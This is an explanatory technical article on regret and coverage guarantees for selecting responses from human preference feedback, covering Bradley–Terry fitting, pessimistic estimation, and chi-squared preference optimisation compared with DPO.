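# Guarantees that selecting high-reward responses from preference feedback improves them: regret and reward bounds in contextual bandits

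## What does it mean to guarantee that a selected response is better?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that use human judgement to steer a language model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a numerical score to those choices. Developers then use the score to pick one of several responses or to train the model towards responses that score well. Since about 2023, theorists have proved bounds on how well such methods can do. Much of this work treats the problem as a contextual bandit, a single-step decision problem in which a context arrives (the prompt), the decision-maker chooses one action (the response), and only the reward of that action counts.

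The bounds are about regret, which is the reward that some good policy would have earned minus the reward that the chosen policy earns. Whether low regret means that selection improves responses depends on how much improvement over the original model was possible, which the regret bound does not include.

### One round of the problem

Suppose a user asks a model to explain why the sky is blue to a ten-year-old. The model writes two explanations, and a person prefers the second. After collecting thousands of such choices on many prompts, developers fit a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that tends to be higher for the responses people preferred. For a new prompt, the model writes several candidates, and a program returns the one with the highest number.

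A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A language model is a policy. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before selection or further training, and it generates the candidate responses. The *learned reward* $\hat r(x,y)$ is a fitted stand-in for the *true reward* $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes. In the theorems, the true reward measures how good a response is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, leave its meaning open. It can be agreement with human preference or whether a proof checker accepts the response, and the mathematics is the same either way.

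*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with a procedure close to this sketch. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward dataset held about 33,000 training prompts. OpenAI then trained the model against the fitted reward in what the paper calls a "bandit environment", where a random customer prompt arrives, the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

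The theory simplifies by treating a finished response as one action chosen in a single step, although a language model writes it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible actions. Human comparisons include only a tiny fraction of them, which is why so many of the theorems depend on coverage, meaning how much probability the data or the reference policy gives to the responses worth choosing. A contextual bandit also has no later turns, so a response that pleases the user at first but misleads them three messages later can still get the highest reward.

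### From search engines to language models

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, because a gambler has to find the best-paying machine by playing. In the ordinary version, each play reveals a payoff. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (conference version 2009, journal version 2012), Yue, Broder and colleagues instead have the learner choose two options in each round and observe only which one wins. Their example is a search engine that has to settle on one of several ranking methods for a new customer. Users don't report their satisfaction on a scale, but the engine can mix the results of two methods on one page and record which method's links people click.

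In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues let the best choice depend on a context, such as information about the user or the query, so the learner had to find a policy instead of a single best option. They also pointed out that "best" may have no clear meaning without absolute rewards. A population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each member's preferences are consistent. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) covers their version among the extensions of the basic problem.

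*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats RLHF for language models as a contextual bandit, with prompts as contexts and responses as actions. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the theory of RLHF back to the dueling-bandit papers. Dueling-bandit algorithms, however, get their comparisons round by round, while language-model developers, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes, typically learn from a fixed batch collected earlier.

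The larger change is that the language-model papers again assume a true reward exists, and they treat human choices as noisy readings of it. Dudík and colleagues took the choices themselves as basic and assumed almost nothing about them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still assumes a true reward. This assumption gives every prompt a best response and rules out circular preferences.

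### How choices depend on rewards

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. An older form of the model assigns each item a positive "strength", and an item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that the strength is $e$ raised to the reward.

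Developers fit the learned reward $\hat r$ by finding the function that makes people's recorded choices most probable. In practice, they minimise the average of the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ won the comparison and $y_l$ lost it. A pair's loss is 0.31 if the winner's fitted reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives some sense of the reward gaps that occur in practice. If two labelers choose independently and each prefers the better response with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. For them to agree 72.6% of the time, $p$ has to be about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6. A gap of 1 would give $p \approx 0.73$ and agreement of only about 61%. The estimate of 1.6 is a rough guide at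 best, because it assumes that every pair of responses has the same gap.

The range of the true reward also matters, because it amounts to an assumption about how consistent people are. Xiong and colleagues let $r^*$ run from 0 to 1. Taken literally under Bradley–Terry, this means that people choose the best possible answer over the worst only 73% of the time. With a range from 0 to 5, that figure rises to 99.3%.

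### Comparisons fix differences, never levels

If two responses have rewards 2 and 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the gap and the win rate unchanged, so no number of comparisons between the responses could distinguish the two cases. The same holds if the added constant differs from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* states as a lemma that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same distribution of preferences.

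Anyone who fits a reward therefore has to pick its level by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that responses written by the labelers scored zero on average. Zhu and colleagues model the reward as a weighted sum of known features and require the weights to add up to zero. Neither convention adds any knowledge about people. Data can distinguish between different scales, however, because doubling all rewards would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one.

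The missing level doesn't affect regret, because regret subtracts one reward from another at the same prompt and the constant cancels. But comparisons alone cannot establish that the best response to a prompt is good. If every candidate answer to a medical question contains the same dangerous dose, people may choose among them for clarity or tone, and the winner will have a high learned reward relative to the rest. Similarly, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean that the model handled the first prompt better. Comparisons between responses to *different* prompts would determine the levels relative to each other, and Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend to that case, but one overall constant would still be undetermined.

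### Regret, and the many things a bound on it can mean

Write $J(\pi;x)$ for the average true reward of a policy's responses to prompt $x$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that results from selection, its regret against a comparator $\pi^*$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi;x)=J(\pi^*;x)-J(\hat\pi;x).$$

The comparator is often the policy that always gives the best response, but Huang and colleagues allow any policy. $J$ averages over the random responses a policy might generate, so a user who gets a single response can get a poor one even when the regret is small.

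Papers differ in how they treat prompts. Huang and colleagues bound the regret on each prompt separately, while Zhu and colleagues bound its average over the distribution of prompts. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) bounds it on the worst prompt. A bound on the worst prompt also holds for the average, but the average regret can be small even when the regret on the worst prompt is large.

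Das and colleagues give an example in which a policy has low average regret but high regret on one prompt. There are $N$ prompts, one of them unusual, with two responses each. On every prompt the true rewards differ by $\log(N-1)$, so labelers pick the better response with probability $1-1/N$. The learner draws $T$ prompts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$, gets one comparison on each, and fits a reward that is linear in two features. It will probably never draw the unusual prompt, and the reward it fits to the others ranks that prompt's two responses in the wrong order. If $N=10{,}000$ and $T=100$, then with probability at least 98% the policy has zero regret on 9,999 prompts and a regret of 9.2 on the last, for an average of 0.0009. The error comes from never sampling that prompt, not from noisy labels.

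A second difference concerns chance. The comparisons are a random sample, and another sample would have led to another learned reward. Some theorems bound the regret *in expectation*, averaged over samples. Others hold *with high probability*, meaning that the bound holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the second kind for a cautious policy, one that marks down responses the data say little about (pessimism). It is proportional to

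$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Extra confidence is cheap: with $d=1{,}000$, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises the bound by about 0.2%.

A high-probability bound doesn't limit how large the regret can be when the bound fails. Suppose the regret is at most 0.1 for 95% of samples and rewards run from 0 to 5. In the remaining 5%, the regret could be as high as 5, so we can conclude only that the expected regret is below 0.35. Conversely, if the expected regret against the best possible policy is 0.01, the chance that the regret reaches 0.1 is at most one in ten.

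The last choice is whether to measure the quality of the final policy or the total regret during learning. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) matches each measure to a situation. A company that collects comparisons from its own users cares about every response it serves while it learns, so regret should be summed over all rounds. A company that pays annotators can show them poor responses during training, as long as the final model is good. Total regret can also be used to bound the regret of a final policy. If total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, then ignoring constants it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.01 per round. A developer who picks the policy of one round at random gets that average as the expected regret, provided new prompts resemble the old ones.

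Papers define the regret of a round differently. Liu and colleagues count the average shortfall of the two responses that the user sees. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, count only the shortfall of the first, on the ground that the user takes the one they like better. This choice matters because their main algorithm draws the second response uniformly at random from all possible actions, so by Liu and colleagues' measure it would keep accumulating regret in every round, however much it had learned. Yue and colleagues had already distinguished "strong" regret, which counts both options, from "weak" regret, which counts only the better of the two.

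Yue and colleagues also measured regret in a different unit, the best option's chance of winning minus one half. In that unit a reward gap of 1 costs 0.23 and a gap of 5 costs only 0.49. As long as rewards stay in a bounded range, the two units agree up to a constant factor, but the constant grows with the range. (Success measured by win rate, a policy's chance of being preferred to a stated opponent, raises questions of its own.)

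### From low regret to improvement

None of these statements mentions the model that the developer started with. To bring it in, add and subtract the comparator's reward:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is the regret. If a theorem bounds it by $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\;\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\varepsilon .$$

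Selection improves on the reference policy by at least the comparator's lead over that policy minus the regret bound. Selection therefore provably makes responses better on average when the bound is smaller than the lead. If the bound is larger, the theorem does not rule out selection making them worse.

The right comparator for this purpose need not be the best policy. Bounds tend to get looser as the comparator moves towards responses that the reference policy seldom produces, so an ambitious comparator brings more room and a larger $\varepsilon$ together. With invented numbers, and a reference policy whose average true reward is 1.0:

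| Comparator | Average true reward | Room for improvement | Regret bound | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy itself | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | at least −0.1 |
| A moderately better policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | at least +0.3 |
| The best possible policy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | at least −0.2 |

If a theorem covers every comparator, as Huang and colleagues' framework permits, all three rows hold at once for the same selected policy, and the developer may use the most favourable, which here is the middle row. In the top row, the only comparator is the reference policy itself. It is no better than the reference policy by definition, so the theorem guarantees only that selection does not make responses much worse. That can be a useful safety property, but it is not evidence of improvement.

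The inequality takes the same form as the regret bound, so a bound on average regret guarantees only an average improvement, and responses to individual prompts can still get worse. In the example of Das and colleagues, if the reference policy chooses between the two responses by a coin flip, it falls short of the best response by 4.6 on every prompt. The learned policy gains 4.6 on 9,999 prompts and loses 4.6 on the unusual one. The average improvement is almost exactly 4.6, but it doesn't help the person who asked the unusual question.

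Lower bounds on regret, which show that a method can fail, need the same care. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which taking the response with the highest learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. On these problems the method never matches the best policy, but it can still improve on the reference policy. If the best policy's expected reward is 0.8 higher than the reference policy's and the regret is 0.1, selection has improved responses by 0.7. To prove that selection makes responses worse than the reference policy's, one has to show that the regret exceeds the gap between the two policies.

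The room is also a difference in true reward, so nobody can observe it directly, and it varies a great deal. On a simple factual question that the model already gets right every time, the room is zero, so no selection method can guarantee an improvement. The room also shrinks as the model improves. As the InstructGPT team noted, developers can repeat the whole procedure starting from the trained model. Suppose the first pass had a room of 0.8 and a regret bound of 0.5, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.3. If the actual gain was 0.5, the remaining room is 0.3, and a second pass with the same regret bound would not guarantee any gain.

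## Is the response with the highest learned reward a good one?

Given a reward fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, the *greedy* policy returns the response that scores highest. Its success depends less on the number of comparisons than on which responses they include, and on some datasets it fails however many comparisons there are. Cautious methods can do better, but only when measured against policies that the data cover.

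### Fitting the reward

Zhu and colleagues write their linear reward as $r^*(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where the vector $\phi(x,y)$ contains $d$ features of a prompt and response and $\theta^*$ contains their weights. For a language model, the features could be the output of the network without its last layer. The features are fixed, so only the weights are unknown. Maximum likelihood, the fitting procedure described earlier, gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the weights. Feature vectors have length at most $L$ and weight vectors have length at most $B$, so every reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$.

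Let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$. The true reward gap in that comparison is $\theta^*\cdot z_i$ and the fitted gap is $\hat\theta\cdot z_i$. Leaving out a small correction term, the error bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat\theta\cdot z_i-\theta^*\cdot z_i\big)^2}\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

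where $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ depends on the range of rewards. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. The paper writes it as $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}$, a distance between weight vectors that depends on the data through $\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$.

The proof compares the loss at $\hat\theta$ with the loss at $\theta^*$. The loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least $\gamma$ in the directions that the comparisons measure. Noise in people's choices gives the loss a small slope at $\theta^*$, which averages out to order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Since $\hat\theta$ has the lowest loss, the rise due to curvature between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ can't exceed the drop due to this slope, so the distance between them is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$.

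The InstructGPT team split each labeler's ranking into pairs before fitting the reward. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for that procedure, although fitting whole rankings gives a more accurate estimate from the same data when samples are large. The assumption that the reward is linear matters more, because when the reward depends nonlinearly on its weights, as in a neural network whose layers are all trained, their bound has an extra term that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

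### An average can hide a large error

Suppose the root-mean-square error over 10,000 comparisons is 0.05. If only one of those comparisons involves some feature, the fitted reward gap for that pair could be wrong by 5, because a squared error of 25 averaged over 10,000 comparisons is 0.0025, which is 0.05 squared.

More generally, if only $k$ of the $n$ comparisons measure some direction in feature space, the bound allows an error of order $\sqrt{d/k}/\gamma$ in that direction, regardless of $n$. A developer who collects a million comparisons of chatty answers to everyday questions may still learn almost nothing about whether people prefer a terse answer with a citation.

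Greedy choice makes this worse because, among many candidates with uncertain scores, the highest-scoring one is disproportionately likely to have a score that is too high.

### Four responses and one unlucky comparison

An example with one prompt and four responses shows that greedy choice can keep an expected regret of at least 0.1. The true weights are $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The third weight only multiplies zeros and is included so that the weights sum to zero.

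| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after the unlucky comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| $y_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| $y_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $y_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The dataset has $n-1$ comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$, one between $y_2$ and $y_3$, and none involving $y_4$. The lack of comparisons with $y_4$ is harmless because its reward differs from that of $y_3$ by exactly the second weight, which the many comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ are enough to estimate accurately. The first weight, which separates $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the other two responses, is a problem because the only evidence about it is the single comparison between $y_2$ and $y_3$.

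Since $y_3$ is better than $y_2$ by 1, the worse response wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the length limit allows (here $B=2$), because a larger weight always makes the observed result more probable. The last column of the table shows the fitted rewards for large $n$. The greedy policy returns $y_1$, with a regret of 1, and further comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ will never correct this.

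Zhu and colleagues state the 0.1 bound for every $n$ above 1, but their written proof assumes $n>500$. It multiplies a 0.26 chance of the upset by a 0.5 chance that the other comparisons turn out typically and by a regret of 1. The bound also holds for smaller $n$. After the upset, greedy choice avoids the regret only if $y_1$ beats $y_2$ so often that a large second weight keeps the first small. By direct calculation, the chance of that is about 2% or less for any $n$, so the expected regret is at least 0.26 for every $n$ above 1.

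Even so, greedy choice can have a higher average reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with equal probability, its average reward is −0.95. For large $n$, greedy choice returns $y_4$ in 73% of datasets and $y_1$ in the rest, so its average reward is about −0.17.

### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is pessimistic maximum likelihood. It starts from the same fitted weights and adds three steps.

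1. Form a confidence set of all the weight vectors whose distance from $\hat\theta$, in the norm above, is within the error bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the true weights are in the set.
2. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the set gives it, measured relative to a baseline feature vector $v$.
3. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

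If $f$ is the radius of the confidence set and $\bar\phi_\pi$ the average feature vector of policy $\pi$, the lowest value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;f\cdot\big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

The first term is the policy's fitted reward, and the second subtracts a penalty that is larger when the data contain fewer comparisons in the direction from $v$ to $\bar\phi_\pi$.

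The regret bound follows quickly. Suppose the true weights are in the confidence set. Then the selected policy is at least as good as its own low estimate, which is at least as high as the comparator's low estimate. So the regret is at most the gap between the comparator's true reward and its low estimate, and that gap is at most twice the comparator's deduction:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\cdot\;\big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|.$$

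The last factor, the coverage factor, concerns only the comparator, so the learned reward can be badly wrong about every other policy without affecting the bound. The inequality holds for any comparator, not just the best policy.

The argument doesn't depend on preference data. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a similar bound for a family of risk measures, which matters to a developer who cares about how bad the bad responses are as well as the average.

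*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why optimism, the opposite approach, suits a learner who can collect new data: the learner tries an overrated option and discovers the error. With a fixed dataset, the error goes unnoticed until deployment. Pessimism, however, can pass over excellent responses that are poorly covered by the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) works through a bandit in which a pessimistic learner picks a suboptimal arm but loses no more than the uncertainty about the best arm.

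### Low compared with what?

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so an estimate can be low only relative to a reference point. The baseline $v$ is that reference point, and the choice of $v$ matters.

In the four-response example, suppose $y_3$ is the baseline, so its value is zero. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the low estimates for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are at most −0.9 and −1.0, so the pessimistic method returns $y_3$ or $y_4$. Its regret is at most 0.1, and falls to zero once the data show that the second weight is positive. Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism succeeds in this case and greedy choice fails.

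As a rule of thumb, they also suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline. In their own example that is $y_2$, which appears in every comparison. The low estimates for $y_3$ and $y_4$ are then negative, because one comparison is too little data to rule out, at any ordinary confidence level, that they are worse than $y_2$. The method therefore returns $y_1$ or $y_2$ whichever way that comparison went. Its regret is at least 1 at every sample size, which is worse than greedy choice.

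The theorem is still correct. The coverage factor for the comparator $y_4$ is about 1 when the baseline is $y_3$ and about $\sqrt n$ when the baseline is $y_2$, and a factor of $\sqrt n$ cancels all the benefit of more data. With baseline $y_2$, the method guarantees a response about as good as $y_2$ or better, and it returns one. But the example shows only that some baseline makes pessimism work, and a developer has to choose the baseline without seeing the true rewards.

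### How much coverage a method needs

No method can avoid the dependence on coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that, over the family of problems with a coverage factor of at most $\Lambda$, every method has a regret of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem. Their proof uses problems with $d/3$ prompts and three responses per prompt. On every prompt, only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve the first response, which is too few to tell whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the second. This lower bound matches the upper bound in $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$, so if the coverage factor doubles, any method needs four times as many comparisons to guarantee the same regret. The rewards in these problems are all small, so the lower bound does not show how much a wide reward range must increase regret.

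For a general language model there may be no known features, and theorists measure coverage with probabilities instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use

$$\mathcal C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts, for comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy. The reference policy itself has $\mathcal C=1$. A policy that always gives one response which the reference policy writes once in a thousand tries has $\mathcal C=1{,}000$. A policy that draws at random from the best 10% of the reference policy's output has $\mathcal C=10$.

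Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the bound is useless when the comparator always gives one ideal answer. Useful comparators spread their probability over many good answers, as best-of-$N$ selection does.

A method has a guarantee under *single-policy coverage* if the number of comparisons it needs depends only on the comparator's $\mathcal C$. Under *all-policy coverage*, the number depends on the largest $\mathcal C$ of any policy the method might output. Greedy choice generally needs all-policy coverage. The reference policy, which is the model the developer started with, has $\mathcal C=1$, so a single-policy guarantee implies that the selected policy is never much worse than that model.

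*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) relaxes the coverage requirement for problems with several steps. Its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparator's individual state-action pairs rather than its complete sequences. This helps when different histories lead to the same state. But a language model's state is normally all the text so far, so the final state and action already identify the complete response, and the relaxation helps little.

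### The price of a wide reward range

The constant $\gamma$ in the error bound comes from the logistic function, whose slope at a reward gap of $z$ is $1/(2+e^{-z}+e^{z})$. The slope is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. Where the slope is small, the probability of winning a comparison barely changes with the size of the gap. A response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8%, so it takes hundreds of comparisons to tell them apart.

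In the proof, $\gamma$ is the slope at the largest gap that the assumptions allow. The regret bound is proportional to $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given bound is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. Increasing the largest gap from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 870.

The paper is inconsistent about the largest reward gap. The lemma states $\gamma=1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, as if this gap were $LB$. But rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by $2LB$, and the proof in the appendix uses $2LB$. If $LB$ itself increases from 1 to 5, the lemma's formula gives the factor of 870, while the proof's formula gives about 5.3 million.

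These figures probably greatly overestimate annotation costs. The proof assumes the largest possible gap for every comparison, but labelers who disagree as often as InstructGPT's did are mostly comparing closer pairs. Their agreement rate suggests a gap of roughly 1.6, where the slope is 0.14. In large samples, the precision of the estimate depends on the gaps that actually occur, as the paper's own variance formula shows.

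There is a real difficulty underneath, though. Near-unanimous choices show which response is better but not by how much, and a linear reward uses the "how much" to score responses that nobody compared. (Whether a developer can escape the exponential factor by choosing which comparisons to collect is a question about online learning.)

### Pessimism by changing one line of the loss

Pessimistic maximum likelihood needs a confidence set over weights, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Huang, Zhan and colleagues obtain a single-policy guarantee without a confidence set by modifying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

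DPO starts from the policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For that policy, the reward equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward and fit $\pi$ directly. Chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO) replaces the logarithm with $h(u)=u+\log u$ and minimises

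$$-\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,h\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\beta\,h\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right),$$

where $y_w$ won comparison $i$ and $y_l$ lost it. It also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to a fixed range.

The extra $u$ corresponds to adding a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$. The coverage coefficient is $\mathcal C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the method directly penalizes poor coverage. The KL term is needed only to keep every probability above zero, which substituting the policy for the reward requires. Any positive weight on the KL term gives the same guarantee.

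To see why this penalty works, let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward gaps on pairs from the reference policy. On the responses of another policy $\pi$, the average error can grow to about $\sqrt{\mathcal C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. A penalty of $\beta\,\mathcal C^\pi$ grows faster than that, so the most by which the method can overrate its own policy is about $\varepsilon^2/\beta$, however far the policy has moved. In return, the comparator pays a penalty of its own, and the regret is at most of order

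$$\sqrt{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathcal C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

A KL penalty grows too slowly to offset the error in the learned reward. If a policy always gives one response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, the error can grow by a factor of 1,000, while the KL divergence is only 13.8.

With the best $\beta$, the theorem gives

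$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant, rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, $V_{\max}$ limits the reward gaps that the trained policies can imply, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. One of those policies has to be the optimum under the combined penalty.

The best $\beta$ depends on $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}$, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. Choosing it without knowing $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}$ gives a bound with $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}$ in place of its square root, which means 100 times as many comparisons when $\mathcal C^{\pi^*}=100$. The number of comparisons also grows faster with the reward range than in the linear analysis. Raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 5, with $V_{\max}=2R_{\max}$, multiplies it by about 220 million, against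 870 in the linear analysis. Huang and colleagues regard an exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but the gap between the two analyses suggests that much of the 220 million comes from the proof technique.

### Where DPO ends up below the reference policy

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with another four-response problem. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a useless response the rest of the time. The safe response has reward 0.5. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the developer doesn't know which. Any dataset that contains neither rare response is consistent with both possible reward functions.

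Take $n=1{,}000$. About one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, and the fit may then settle on the wrong reward function. With that wrong reward and $\beta=0.05$ for both methods, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Policy | Probability of safe response | Probability of bad rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
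| $\chi$PO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

DPO has made the model worse than it was at the start, while $\chi$PO has improved it using the same learned reward. Under DPO's KL penalty, a reward advantage can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Under $\chi$PO's combined penalty, the limit is about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. Here $R_{\max}/\beta = 20$, so the limits are about 485 million and 21.

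A better choice of $\beta$ would prevent DPO's failure in this problem. At $\beta=0.14$, its regret against the safe response is about 0.03, compared with 0.003 for $\chi$PO at $\beta=0.05$. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that no $\beta$ works in general. They also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, a popular fix, fails on these problems.

Their experiment points the same way. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline:

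| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the noise. $\chi$PO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. On this task, it would therefore help a developer little if both settings were well tuned, but it would greatly reduce the loss from tuning them badly. The model is small and the judge is another model, so these results are modest evidence about larger systems with human raters.

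### Fitting a reward first or training the policy directly

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare DPO with the two-step route of fitting a reward and then optimising a policy against it. They assume linear rewards with $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. Leaving out constants and coverage factors, the regret bounds are

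$$\text{reward first: }\ \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy.

A developer who fits a reward first can set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the first term. In DPO, setting $\beta$ to zero would make the second term infinite, so the best choice is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a rate of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Which method has the better rate then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe. With $n=100{,}000$, $d_R=1{,}000$ and $d_P=10{,}000$, the statistical terms are 0.10 for reward-first learning and 0.32 for DPO. If $\beta$ has to stay at 0.1, DPO's statistical term becomes smaller than that of reward-first learning only after about 10 million comparisons.

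The ranking of reward-first learning and DPO can reverse if the true reward is not linear in the chosen features. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* shows that reward-first learning then has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO's corresponding error shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, so a developer with enough comparisons can reduce it by lowering $\beta$.

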